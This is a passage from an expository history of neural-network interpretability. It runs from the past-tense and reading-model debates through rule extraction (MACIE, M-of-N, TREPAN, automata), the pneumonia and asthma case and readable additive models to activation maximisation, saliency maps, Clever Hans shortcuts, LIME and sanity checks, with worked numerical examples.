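Pinker and Prince also found a simpler cause for the childlike mistakes, which began when the experimenters changed the training set from mostly irregular verbs to mostly regular ones. They argued that the words children know and hear do not change so suddenly at that stage. If so, the resemblance to children came from the experimenters' schedule and not from how the network learned.

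Supporters of neural networks replied that the criticism applied to only one program. In 1991 Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach published a past-tense network with hidden units and a different code for sounds, and Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman showed that a network with hidden units could lose and regain irregular verbs even when its vocabulary stayed the same. These results answer the objection about the schedule in principle, and much of the objection about the sound code. But a network still can't distinguish "ring" from "wring" unless it also receives something besides sound, such as meaning.

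Pinker and Prince's main question was whether the mind uses a rule for regular verbs, and neither side could settle it by comparing mistakes. A network with hidden units might contain something equivalent to the rule, and its builders would have to inspect those units to find out. Other researchers had by then begun trying to rewrite trained networks as explicit rules. The older network had been easier to inspect because people had labelled all its units. In these models, a programmer assigns meanings to the input and output units (Marcus 2003), but nobody assigns meanings to the hidden units.

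### McCloskey's argument

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), Michael McCloskey, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, asked what a psychologist has explained after training a network that behaves like a person. His main example was a network by Mark Seidenberg and McClelland that read words aloud and reproduced many findings about human readers, such as their slowness with rare, irregularly spelled words.

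McCloskey imagined someone presenting a sealed box that pronounces words as human readers do and calling the box a theory of reading. Psychologists would object that the box imitates readers without explaining them. The objection still applies if the box turns out to contain a network and its builder can't say what the network has learned. The builder can describe the layers, the training rule and the examples, and say that knowledge of spelling lies in the weights, but the same description would fit many networks that behave differently. A theory has to state which regularities the network has picked up and how it uses them to pronounce a given word.

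By this standard, the symmetry network has a theory, because its builders could explain what each weight was for and why the pattern had to work. The family-tree network has a partial theory, and NETtalk has very little. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not claim more for NETtalk. They thought it was too simple to be a good model of how people learn to read, since children can already talk when they start learning to read and the network had no representation of whole words.

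McCloskey wanted psychologists to keep using networks. He compared them to animal models in medicine, which let researchers do things they cannot do to a patient. Psychologists can record every unit in a network, damage any connection and start again from the same weights, but they still have to study the network to produce a theory. Bullinaria (1994) did some of that work for reading in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, which applied cluster analysis and three other statistical methods to the hidden units of a newer network.

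## Turning trained networks into rules, 1988 to 2015

McCloskey objected to the sealed box as a psychologist, and engineers who built expert systems had a more practical version of the same complaint. An expert system is a program that gives advice in a specialised field, such as medical diagnosis, using if-then rules that its builders have collected from human experts. It can explain its advice by printing the rules it used, but a trained network contains no such rules.

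Physicians wanted medical advice programs to explain their decisions. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on such a program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45. More than half of these physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they weren't typical, but ratings did not differ noticeably between subgroups.

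The difficulty with expert systems was the effort of writing the rules. *A Connectionist Expert System that Actually Works* describes THEO, a forecasting program that needed about 700 rules to match a skilled human forecaster using the same methods.

### Rules that nobody had written

Stephen Gallant, of Northeastern University in Boston, wanted the explanations without the cost. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) described his system, MACIE, which he presented to a wider readership in 1988. MACIE stored its knowledge as a table of whole-number weights, which it learned from examples using a modified perceptron rule.

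One of his test problems was an imaginary plant that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. The network had to choose between eight faults and normal operation using eight unreliable readings. It scored about 810 out of 1,000, compared with 513 for always giving the most common answer. It could also diagnose a hydrogen fault when both hydrogen gauges looked normal but the other readings fitted the pattern, a case that a handwritten rule about the hydrogen gauges would have missed.

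A smaller example shows where the explanations come from. It has three findings, V1 to V3, and three possible conclusions:

| Conclusion | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

A finding counts as +1 if it is true, −1 if it is false and 0 while it is unknown. The conclusion with the largest sum wins. If V2 is true and the other two findings are unknown, the sums for G1, G2 and G3 are 1, −3 and 4. G3 leads G2 by 7, and the unknown findings can change that gap by at most 2, so G2 cannot win. The program then asks the user about V3.

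If V3 is true, G1 wins whatever the other findings are, so the rule "if V3, then G1" justifies the conclusion. If V3 is false, G3 wins only because V2 is true, so the rule becomes "if V2 and not V3, then G3". The table contains neither rule, but both are exactly true of the network. Each covers only some of the possible cases, and describing a larger network can take a very long list of rules.

### Two kinds of method

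In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), Andrews, Diederich and Tickle reviewed the existing methods and argued that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. They sorted the methods mainly by how much of the network's interior each one used. "Decompositional" methods turn each unit into a rule. "Pedagogical" methods ignore the interior, give the network inputs, and learn rules from its outputs.

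The survey also evaluated the rules themselves. *Understanding the data*, a set of notes that draws on it, lists the criteria as accuracy, comprehensibility, consistency and fidelity. Accuracy is how often the rules give the right answer, and fidelity is how often they match the network's answer. If a network wrongly classifies a healthy patient as ill, a rule that does the same increases fidelity but reduces accuracy.

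### At least M of N

The obvious way to turn a unit into rules is to search for every set of inputs whose weights add up to more than the unit's threshold and write each set as a rule. The number of possible sets doubles with each added input. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano tried this method on a medical network in 1988. They allowed at most four conditions per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs.

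Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that many such rules were variations on a single one, of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true". They looked for rules of this form directly. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 5 and six inputs, each on or off:

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

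The method has six steps:

1. Group the inputs with similar weights, joining the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. A, B, C and D form one group here, and E and F another.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group, which gives 2.0 and 0.15.
3. Drop any group that can't affect whether the unit comes on. The large weights can add up to 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. E and F add at most 0.3, which never carries the total past 5, so they go.
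4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, to repair any damage from the averaging. Nothing needs repairing here.
5. Write the unit as a rule. It comes on when 2.0 times the number of active inputs among A, B, C and D is more than 5.
6. Simplify the rule to "at least three of these four".

It would take four ordinary if-then rules to describe this unit, one for each set of three. A unit that requires "at least 10 of 20" would take 184,756.

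The rule matches the original unit exactly, because even the three smallest of the large weights add up to 5.9, while the two largest, with E and F, reach only 4.4. The match would fail if the threshold were 5.95, because B, C and D would leave the unit off, while any other three of the four would switch it on. No rule that treats all four inputs alike can reproduce that. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Towell and Shavlik, gives an example that is almost as close. Four inputs of weight 1.1 and one of 6.1 add up to 10.5, just below the threshold of 10.9, so the method can discard the four small ones.

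Towell and Shavlik also started with networks that were easier to read than most. Their program KBANN built a network from approximate rules in the scientific literature, with a named unit for each term. Backpropagation then corrected the weights. The method assumes that the units keep their original meanings during training, and that each is either almost fully on or almost fully off. The hidden unit that Rumelhart and his colleagues had trained to take four levels would break the second assumption.

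### What the DNA rules captured

The main tests used two problems in molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out before it makes a protein. The starting rules for promoters were so strict that they rejected all 106 examples, including the 53 real promoters.

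On the promoter problem, the method of searching for all sufficient sets, with limits to keep it practical, produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. Towell and Shavlik printed nine M-of-N rules, some still containing weights, from a network of about 3,000 connections, and conceded that the rules were "somewhat murky". They judged comprehensibility by the size of the rule sets and their own reading, and never asked biologists to use the rules.

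The original rules required a match at every position, but the rules extracted from the trained network accepted a partial match and showed which changes mattered. In one of them, a T at a certain position counts in favour of a promoter, but a C or a G there rules it out. The network had also learned to ignore the group of original rules about the twist of the DNA. Other learning programs dropped the same group, so the reason probably lay in the data rather than the method.

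The rules were about as accurate as the networks on new examples. Towell and Shavlik measured the rules' fidelity to the networks on the training examples and found that it was 93 per cent for splice junctions and 99 per cent for promoters. But when the network was wrong, the rules gave the same answer only 31 per cent of the time for splice junctions and 10 per cent for promoters.

Towell and Shavlik thought that extraction removed small weights that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. This helps anyone who wants a better classifier, but when the network gets a case wrong, the rules usually get it right and so can't explain the mistake.

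The best evidence that the method could recover what a network had learned came from artificial problems, where the true rule was known. Towell and Shavlik built networks from deliberately damaged versions of the rule, trained them on examples, and extracted rules from them. On the simpler of two problems, they recovered the original rules in four of five trials, and in the fifth the rules contained some useless conditions. On the harder problem, where the rule was "exactly two of these six properties", the networks failed to learn from seven of the 15 damaged starting points, but whenever they did learn, the method recovered the correct rule.

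### Questioning the network

TREPAN, the best-known pedagogical method, needs no access to the network's weights. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treated the network as an oracle, which they could query any number of times, and used its outputs to build a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above a certain value, in which each result leads to another test or to a final answer.

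Ordinary programs grow such trees from the training data alone, and they run short of examples near the bottom. If 303 heart patients divide evenly at each test, fewer than 20 are left in each group after four tests. TREPAN avoids the shortage by inventing patients:

1. The network labels its own training examples, and its answers replace the correct ones where the two differ.
2. At each branch, the program makes up further examples until it has at least 1,000, and the network labels these too. The program draws each value at random, following the frequencies in the training data, but keeps to the conditions that lead to that branch.
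3. The program picks the test that best separates the network's answers. A test can be a single condition or an "at least M of N" rule.
4. It then extends whichever branch offers the largest possible gain in fidelity.
5. A branch ends when nearly all its examples receive the same answer, and the whole tree stops at 15 tests.

For step 4, the program multiplies the share of examples that reach a branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 40 per cent of examples reach, with 10 per cent disagreement, scores 0.04, so it comes before one that 10 per cent reach, with 30 per cent disagreement, which scores 0.03.

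Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four problems and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that builds decision trees directly from the data. The first four columns give their results on examples outside the training set.

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network mistakes that TREPAN repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
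| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

The last column can be calculated from the others, because when a tree and a network disagree in a task with two possible answers, exactly one of them is wrong. For promoters, the network is wrong on 9.4 per cent of examples, the tree is wrong on 12.4 per cent, and they disagree on 14.3 per cent, so both are wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3)/2 = 3.75 per cent, or 40 per cent of the network's mistakes. The heart-disease tree is a fair guide to its network's mistakes and the promoter tree is a poor one, although their fidelity differs by less than nine percentage points.

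TREPAN's trees were small, with about 9 to 12 tests on average. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's tree had 155 tests and TREPAN's had 10, although a TREPAN test can combine several conditions. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by size and, like Towell and Shavlik, did not test it on readers. TREPAN also worked on noisy data. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports a tree that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark as accurately as the network it was extracted from.

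TREPAN uses the network much as Ashby's engineer used the sealed box, working only from inputs and outputs. Its trees therefore can't show how the network works inside, but the method can be applied to any classifier. M-of-N rules describe individual units, so they are closer to the network's own steps, but only if those units still represent what their names suggest.

### From recurrent networks to automata

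Most of these methods were for networks in which signals run only from input to output. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues found this was still true in *Truth will come to light* (1998), three years after the survey. A recurrent network also feeds some of its activations back into itself, so it can read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry information forward. It is naturally described as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol.

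In 1992 Lee Giles and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to tell which strings of 0s and 1s obeyed a simple grammar, and then extracted automata from them. They divided the range of each state unit's activation into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as a possible state of the automaton. They fed in each symbol from the starting state, noted which combination the network moved to, and repeated this from every new state until no more appeared. They then used a standard procedure to merge states whose differences didn't affect the answer.

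Suppose a network has learned to accept strings with an odd number of 1s and has a single state unit, which starts at 0.10. Splitting its range at 0.5 gives two possible states:

| Activation before | Symbol | Activation after | Change of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 | low to low |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.88 | low to high |
| 0.88 | 0 | 0.93 | high to high |
| 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 | high to low |

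Those four lines are a complete automaton for parity, which a perceptron can compute only if one of its units is connected to every point. Giles and colleagues extracted some automata that classified new strings better than the original networks did. One likely reason is that small errors in a network's activations can build up over a long string, while an automaton is always in exactly one of its states.

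The extracted automaton depends on how the researcher divides the network's activations into intervals. If two activations in the same interval would lead to different answers later, the automaton treats them as one state and gets some strings wrong. John Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that coarse measurements can make a network look like a finite automaton when it is not one. Testing the automaton against the network on long new strings is a partial safeguard. In *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, Baron described the whole approach as belonging to the more restricted field of formal languages.

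Language models also process sequences, but they have far too many internal states to list, so recent work looks for rules that describe parts of a model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Dan Friedman and colleagues extracted rules from GPT-2 small, an early language model. One kind of rule makes a word more likely after a certain pattern. For example, the name of a Canadian city followed by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. Another kind blocks such an effect, as "Montreal" might in this example. For most of the features they studied, about 100 rules of the first kind per feature gave a good description. That is a long list for one feature, and it covers only one step of the model's computation.

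### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether learning programs could help doctors decide whether to admit pneumonia patients to hospital or treat them at home. Gregory Cooper and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die. They built the models from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others.

Two accounts of the project give different impressions of how well the neural networks did. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, wrote with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the networks had been the most accurate models. On one set of data, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

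Cooper and colleagues used a measure closer to the doctors' decision. For each model, they took the patients with the lowest predicted risk and counted how many had died. When this group contained about 30 per cent of patients, every model had an error rate below 1.5 per cent. For groups of between 10 and 60 per cent, the eight models' error rates were always within one percentage point of each other, so replacing the neural network with another model would have made little difference to accuracy by this measure.

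One of the other methods learned if-then rules, and on one set of data it produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. This shortcut came from good hospital practice rather than careless data collection. A program that used the rule to decide who could stay at home would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive.

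Caruana and colleagues had no doubt that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, since the patients were the same, but their account presents this as an inference rather than a test result. A simple test would have been to change the asthma entry to "no asthma" in the records of patients with asthma and see whether the predicted risk went up.

The project's members decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. They could have found a way to correct the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that the rule learner had not revealed. They had no way of reading the networks to look for such patterns.

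### Readable by design

Caruana and colleagues drew the conclusion that in medicine it is better to train a model that people can read from the start. Bau traces this approach to the decision trees and generalised additive models of the 1980s. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

For example, a doctor can see from the curve for age how much each extra year adds to the risk, whatever the other inputs are. Caruana and colleagues added a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs, which they could draw as coloured maps.

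On the pneumonia data, their model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly above the 0.846 of random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but this time the researchers could see the pattern in the model itself. They also found other suspicious terms, such as a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain, who probably also receive care sooner. An expert can redraw the curve for such a term or set it to zero. Deleting the asthma column before training is less reliable, because the model may pick up the same pattern from other entries correlated with asthma.

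In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who develops readable models, argued that no explanation can match the original model everywhere, because it would then be the same model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about it the other 10 per cent, and a user facing a particular case doesn't know whether the explanation is right about that case.

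Defenders of extraction can reply that fidelity is at least measurable, so users know how far to trust the rules in general. They can also use the extracted model in place of the network, in which case its fidelity no longer matters. Craven and Shavlik's results support this use, since the tree they extracted from the heart-disease network was almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the one C4.5 grew from the data. But C4.5 is a weak baseline by later standards. Like most tree programs of its time, it chooses one test at a time, while Bau points out that newer algorithms search for the best tree as a whole.

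The pneumonia study shows why average fidelity is not enough. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma, and the asthma input changes the network's decision for one in 20 of them. A tree that leaves out asthma can still agree with the network on 99.5 per cent of patients. Measuring fidelity separately for patients with asthma would reveal the disagreement, but only if someone thinks to check asthma. With an additive model, a doctor can check every curve without suspecting a particular problem beforehand, and needs only enough medical knowledge to recognise a wrong one.

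That advantage depends on inputs that mean something to the reader, such as age or asthma. In a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of individual points, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a curve for one point or a decision tree that begins by testing it.

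## Looking for what image networks respond to, 2009 to 2019

NETtalk was already too large for anyone to read weight by weight, and the networks that learned to recognise photographs in the 2010s were thousands of times larger. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes one that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Its last layer alone had about four million weights (4,096 × 1,000).

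A researcher can still interpret the first layer of such a network by drawing each unit's weights as a small picture, because these units take their input directly from pixels. The picture often shows an edge at some angle. Drawing the weights of a deeper unit doesn't produce a picture of anything, because its inputs are other units. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus complained that researchers still had little insight into how these networks worked, which left designers to rely on trial and error.

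Most researchers therefore stopped trying to read the weights. Instead, they looked for the input that most activated a given unit, and for the parts of an input that affected the network's answer.

### Activation maximisation

The obvious way to find out what excites a unit is to run many pictures through the network and keep those that activate it most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, saw two difficulties with this. Someone has to work out what the pictures have in common, and perhaps only a part of each one matters. They proposed constructing the input instead, by solving

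maximise h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed size. Without the limit on size, the procedure could often raise the activation just by making every pixel value larger.

The backward pass of backpropagation can continue down to the input and compute how a unit's activation would change with each pixel. The method, called activation maximisation, uses these slopes to climb:

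1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Compute the slope of the activation with respect to every pixel, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Change each pixel a little, in proportion to its slope.
4. Scale the image back to the fixed size, and repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising.

Suppose a unit has only two pixels as input, with weights of 3 and 4. The slopes are then always 3 and 4. With a fixed size of 1 and steps of a tenth of the slope, the climb goes as follows:

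| Step | First pixel | Second pixel | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 4.04 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 4.56 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4.80 |
| in the end | 0.60 | 0.80 | 5.00 |

The final pixels are in the ratio 3 to 4, the same as the weights, so for a first-layer unit the method only returns the picture of the weights. In deeper layers the slopes change as the image changes, and the climb may end on a peak that isn't the highest.

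Erhan and colleagues tested this on networks with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural photographs. For each unit, they started the search from nine random images, and to their surprise most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Each pattern excited mainly the unit it was made for. The patterns for some third-layer units in the digit networks resembled digits, and those for some units in the photograph networks showed corners.

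The method worked on patches of 12 by 12 pixels, but at 20 by 20 the climbs no longer all ended at the same pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple. They also had no objective way to compare it with other methods, so they judged the pictures by eye.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to full photographs and to the output unit for each class. They maximised the raw score for the class rather than the probability that the network calculates from all the scores, because the probability can also rise when the other scores fall. If two classes both score 2, each has a probability of 50 per cent. Lowering the second score to 0 raises the first class's probability to 88 per cent without changing its score. The images they produced combined several aspects of a class in a way no photograph would.

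Chris Olah and colleagues argued in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that optimising an image to excite a unit separates what causes the unit to respond from what tends to accompany the cause. If the photographs that most excite a unit all show dogs on grass, for example, they don't show whether it is responding to the dogs or the grass. An image generated from scratch would need to contain only the one that causes the response.

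### Google's face and cat units

The best-known search for meaningful units was a Google project presented at a conference in 2012. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could develop a face detector without being told which images contained faces. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion weights to reconstruct the frames from its own internal code. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

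They then looked for a face unit among the trained units. The test set had 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces. For each unit, they found its lowest and highest activation, tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds in between, and recorded the accuracy at the best one. The reported result is that of the best unit in the network. They did the same for human bodies and cat faces, with these results:

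| | Always answering "no" | Best unit before training | Best of 100,000 linear filters | Best unit after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.6% |

Le and colleagues used patches from the training pictures as the linear filters and compared them directly with each test image. Elsewhere they report 76.7 per cent for bodies and 74.8 per cent for cats.

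A program that labeled every image "not a face" would have made 13,026 mistakes on the face test, and the best unit made about 6,800. That is a real improvement, but the unit was far from a reliable face detector. Le and colleagues chose the unit and its threshold using the same images on which they reported its accuracy. With 37,000 images, luck can't account for much of the result, and the linear filters had the same advantage.

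A more serious weakness is that the faces came from one collection of photographs and nearly all the other images from another. As in the story of the tanks, a unit could score well by responding to some other difference between the two sets. This is less likely because, when Le and colleagues removed the frames with detectable faces from the training data, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, below that of the best linear filter. The test on human bodies avoids the problem because all its images came from the same collection. In that test, the best unit beat the best filter by a margin similar to that in the face test.

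The researchers checked what the face unit responded to by looking at the 48 test images that activated it most and by running activation maximisation on it. Both methods produced faces. They noted that noise can mislead the first method and that the second can stop at a local maximum, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either result alone. They did not report removing the unit, so the results don't show whether the rest of the network used it.

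### Saliency maps

A saliency map, like the one that exposed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs, shows which pixels mattered in one particular picture. Simonyan and colleagues explained the idea with a single linear unit, whose score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

If pixel xᵢ rises by a small amount d and the others stay the same, the score rises by wᵢd, so the slope of the score with respect to that pixel is wᵢ. The gradient is the list of all these slopes, which here is the list of weights. An ADALINE operator who copied the knob settings into a 4 by 4 square would have drawn this unit's saliency map, which is the same for every image.

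In a deep network the slopes depend on the picture. Suppose one hidden unit outputs x₁ − x₂ when that is positive, another outputs x₂ − x₁ when that is positive, and each outputs zero otherwise. The score is twice the first output plus three times the second. For pixels of 0.8 and 0.2, only the first unit is on, and the slopes are 2 and −2. For 0.2 and 0.8, only the second is on, and the slopes are −3 and 3. The network behaves like a different linear unit near each of these two pictures.

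Simonyan and colleagues needed only one backward pass for each map. They ignored the signs of the slopes and, in colour pictures, kept the largest of the three slopes at each point. They tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. The error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 for the winner, which had learned from examples with the boxes already drawn. Their network had learned only from class labels, so the maps must have contained useful information about where objects were. But the test measured how well a map located the object, so if a network had relied on something in the background, an accurate map would have scored badly.

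The gradient can also fail to show a pixel's contribution to the score. Suppose the score equals a pixel's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher values. At a value of 2, the gradient is zero, although the pixel produced the whole score. A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the pixel's change in value. In this example, the average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives 1, the full score.

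### The watermark on the horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to show that an image classifier relied on a shortcut. The title refers to a horse that seemed able to count but was picking up cues from the people around him. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the classifier's final score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score. In a linear unit without a constant term, pixel i gets the share wᵢxᵢ. With weights of 3 and −1 and pixel values of 2 and 1, the score of 5 divides into 6 and −1.

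One study compared two classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small patches of a picture as a long list of numbers. Both did very well on the usual tests. The study also mapped which parts of a photograph influenced each classifier's output. For a photograph of a horse and rider, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher-vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the picture's source.

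About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the collection's organisers gathered the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a copyright watermark. Neither the organisers nor the people who used the collection in competitions noticed the watermarks for many years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested what the map showed by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher-vector model's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's classification changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on the deep network. These edits are stronger evidence than the map alone, and Minsky's story of the Bach chorales includes no such test.

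It was the other model, not the deep network, that relied on the watermark, though the story sometimes serves as a warning about neural networks. The deep network had learned a different shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the borders of the others. When a picture had blue sky at its edges, the filling was plain blue, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by that. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected its answers.

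Nobody had spotted this when looking through the maps by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with a program that sorts all of a class's maps into groups, so that a person can look at a few typical ones from each. The program sorted the Fisher-vector model's horse maps into four groups: a horse with a rider, hurdles and similar surroundings, a tag on an upright picture, and a tag on a wide one.

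### Wolves, huskies and snow

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin reported another well-known shortcut in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Their classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They had made it bad on purpose to test whether people would notice, training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did.

The explanations came from their method, LIME, which queries a classifier much as TREPAN does, but only on variations of one input. It hides different parts of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The parts with the largest weights are the explanation.

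Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier had labelled eight correctly, but it had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
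| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the same students answered both times, and some might have thought of snow on a second look anyway. The experiment also used only a bad classifier, so it can't show whether explanations help people tell a good classifier from a bad one.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested that separately with text. One classifier sorted messages from discussion groups on atheism and Christianity, partly by their headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0 per cent on held-back messages but 57.3 per cent on websites about the same subjects. A second version, trained without many of these clues, scored 88.6 per cent on the messages and 69.0 per cent on the websites. Anyone choosing by the message scores would have picked the classifier that did worse on the websites. People recruited online, who weren't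 experts in machine learning, usually picked the better one after seeing explanations of how the classifiers sorted six or fewer messages.

### Random directions

Looking at the pictures that most excite a unit assumes that single units are the right things to look at. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by comparing single units with randomly weighted sums of the activations of all the units in a layer. Such a sum corresponds to a random direction in the space of activations, whereas a single unit corresponds to the direction that gives it a weight of 1 and the others 0.

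Szegedy and colleagues ranked pictures held back from training by these sums and looked at the highest-ranked ones. For handwritten digits, the pictures that activated one unit most strongly shared a round stroke at the bottom. Those with the highest sums in one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They found the same pattern with photographs in AlexNet, a leading image network of the time. They concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual units.

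Another explanation is that people can find a common theme in almost any row of similar pictures. Szegedy and colleagues described the rows of pictures on their own and did not report asking independent observers. Under either explanation, a row of pictures with a common theme is weak evidence that a unit has a special role. Le and colleagues measured the accuracy of Google's face unit as well as showing a row of faces, but they never reported how accurate random combinations of its neighbours would have been.

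Szegedy and colleagues also found that changes too small to see could make AlexNet classify a photograph as an ostrich when it had classified the original correctly. The pictures that most strongly activate a unit therefore describe its behaviour on ordinary photographs, but may not show how it responds to slightly altered versions of them.

Later work somewhat strengthened the case for single units again. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) compared each unit's activity with labelled concepts and found units that matched "tree" in networks that had not been taught the concept. This is better evidence than a person's impression of ten pictures. But many units respond to several unrelated things, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives this as a main reason for preferring directions to units. Work on language models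 has mostly followed that preference.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a similar control for saliency maps. Their main test has three steps:

1. Compute the map for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down.
3. Compute the map again after each layer and compare it with the original.

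The network has now lost what it learned, so a map that stays the same can't have depended on that learning. A second test trains a new network on the same pictures with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares the two networks' maps.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as expected from the linear unit, where new weights give a new map. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the activations of a late layer, also passed. Guided Backprop failed. It sets negative slopes to zero at each unit during the backward pass, and people liked its crisp outlines. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled, and they looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network.

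After scrambling, the integrated gradients maps still looked like the bird in the photograph, but the signs of their values no longer agreed with the original. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies slopes by pixel values. For example, if a row of five pixels has values 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the random slopes are 0.3, −0.7, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9, the products are 0, 0, 0.5, −0.2 and 0. The map marks exactly the two bright pixels, as it would with any nonzero slopes. The outline of a bird in such a map may therefore come from the photograph rather than the network.

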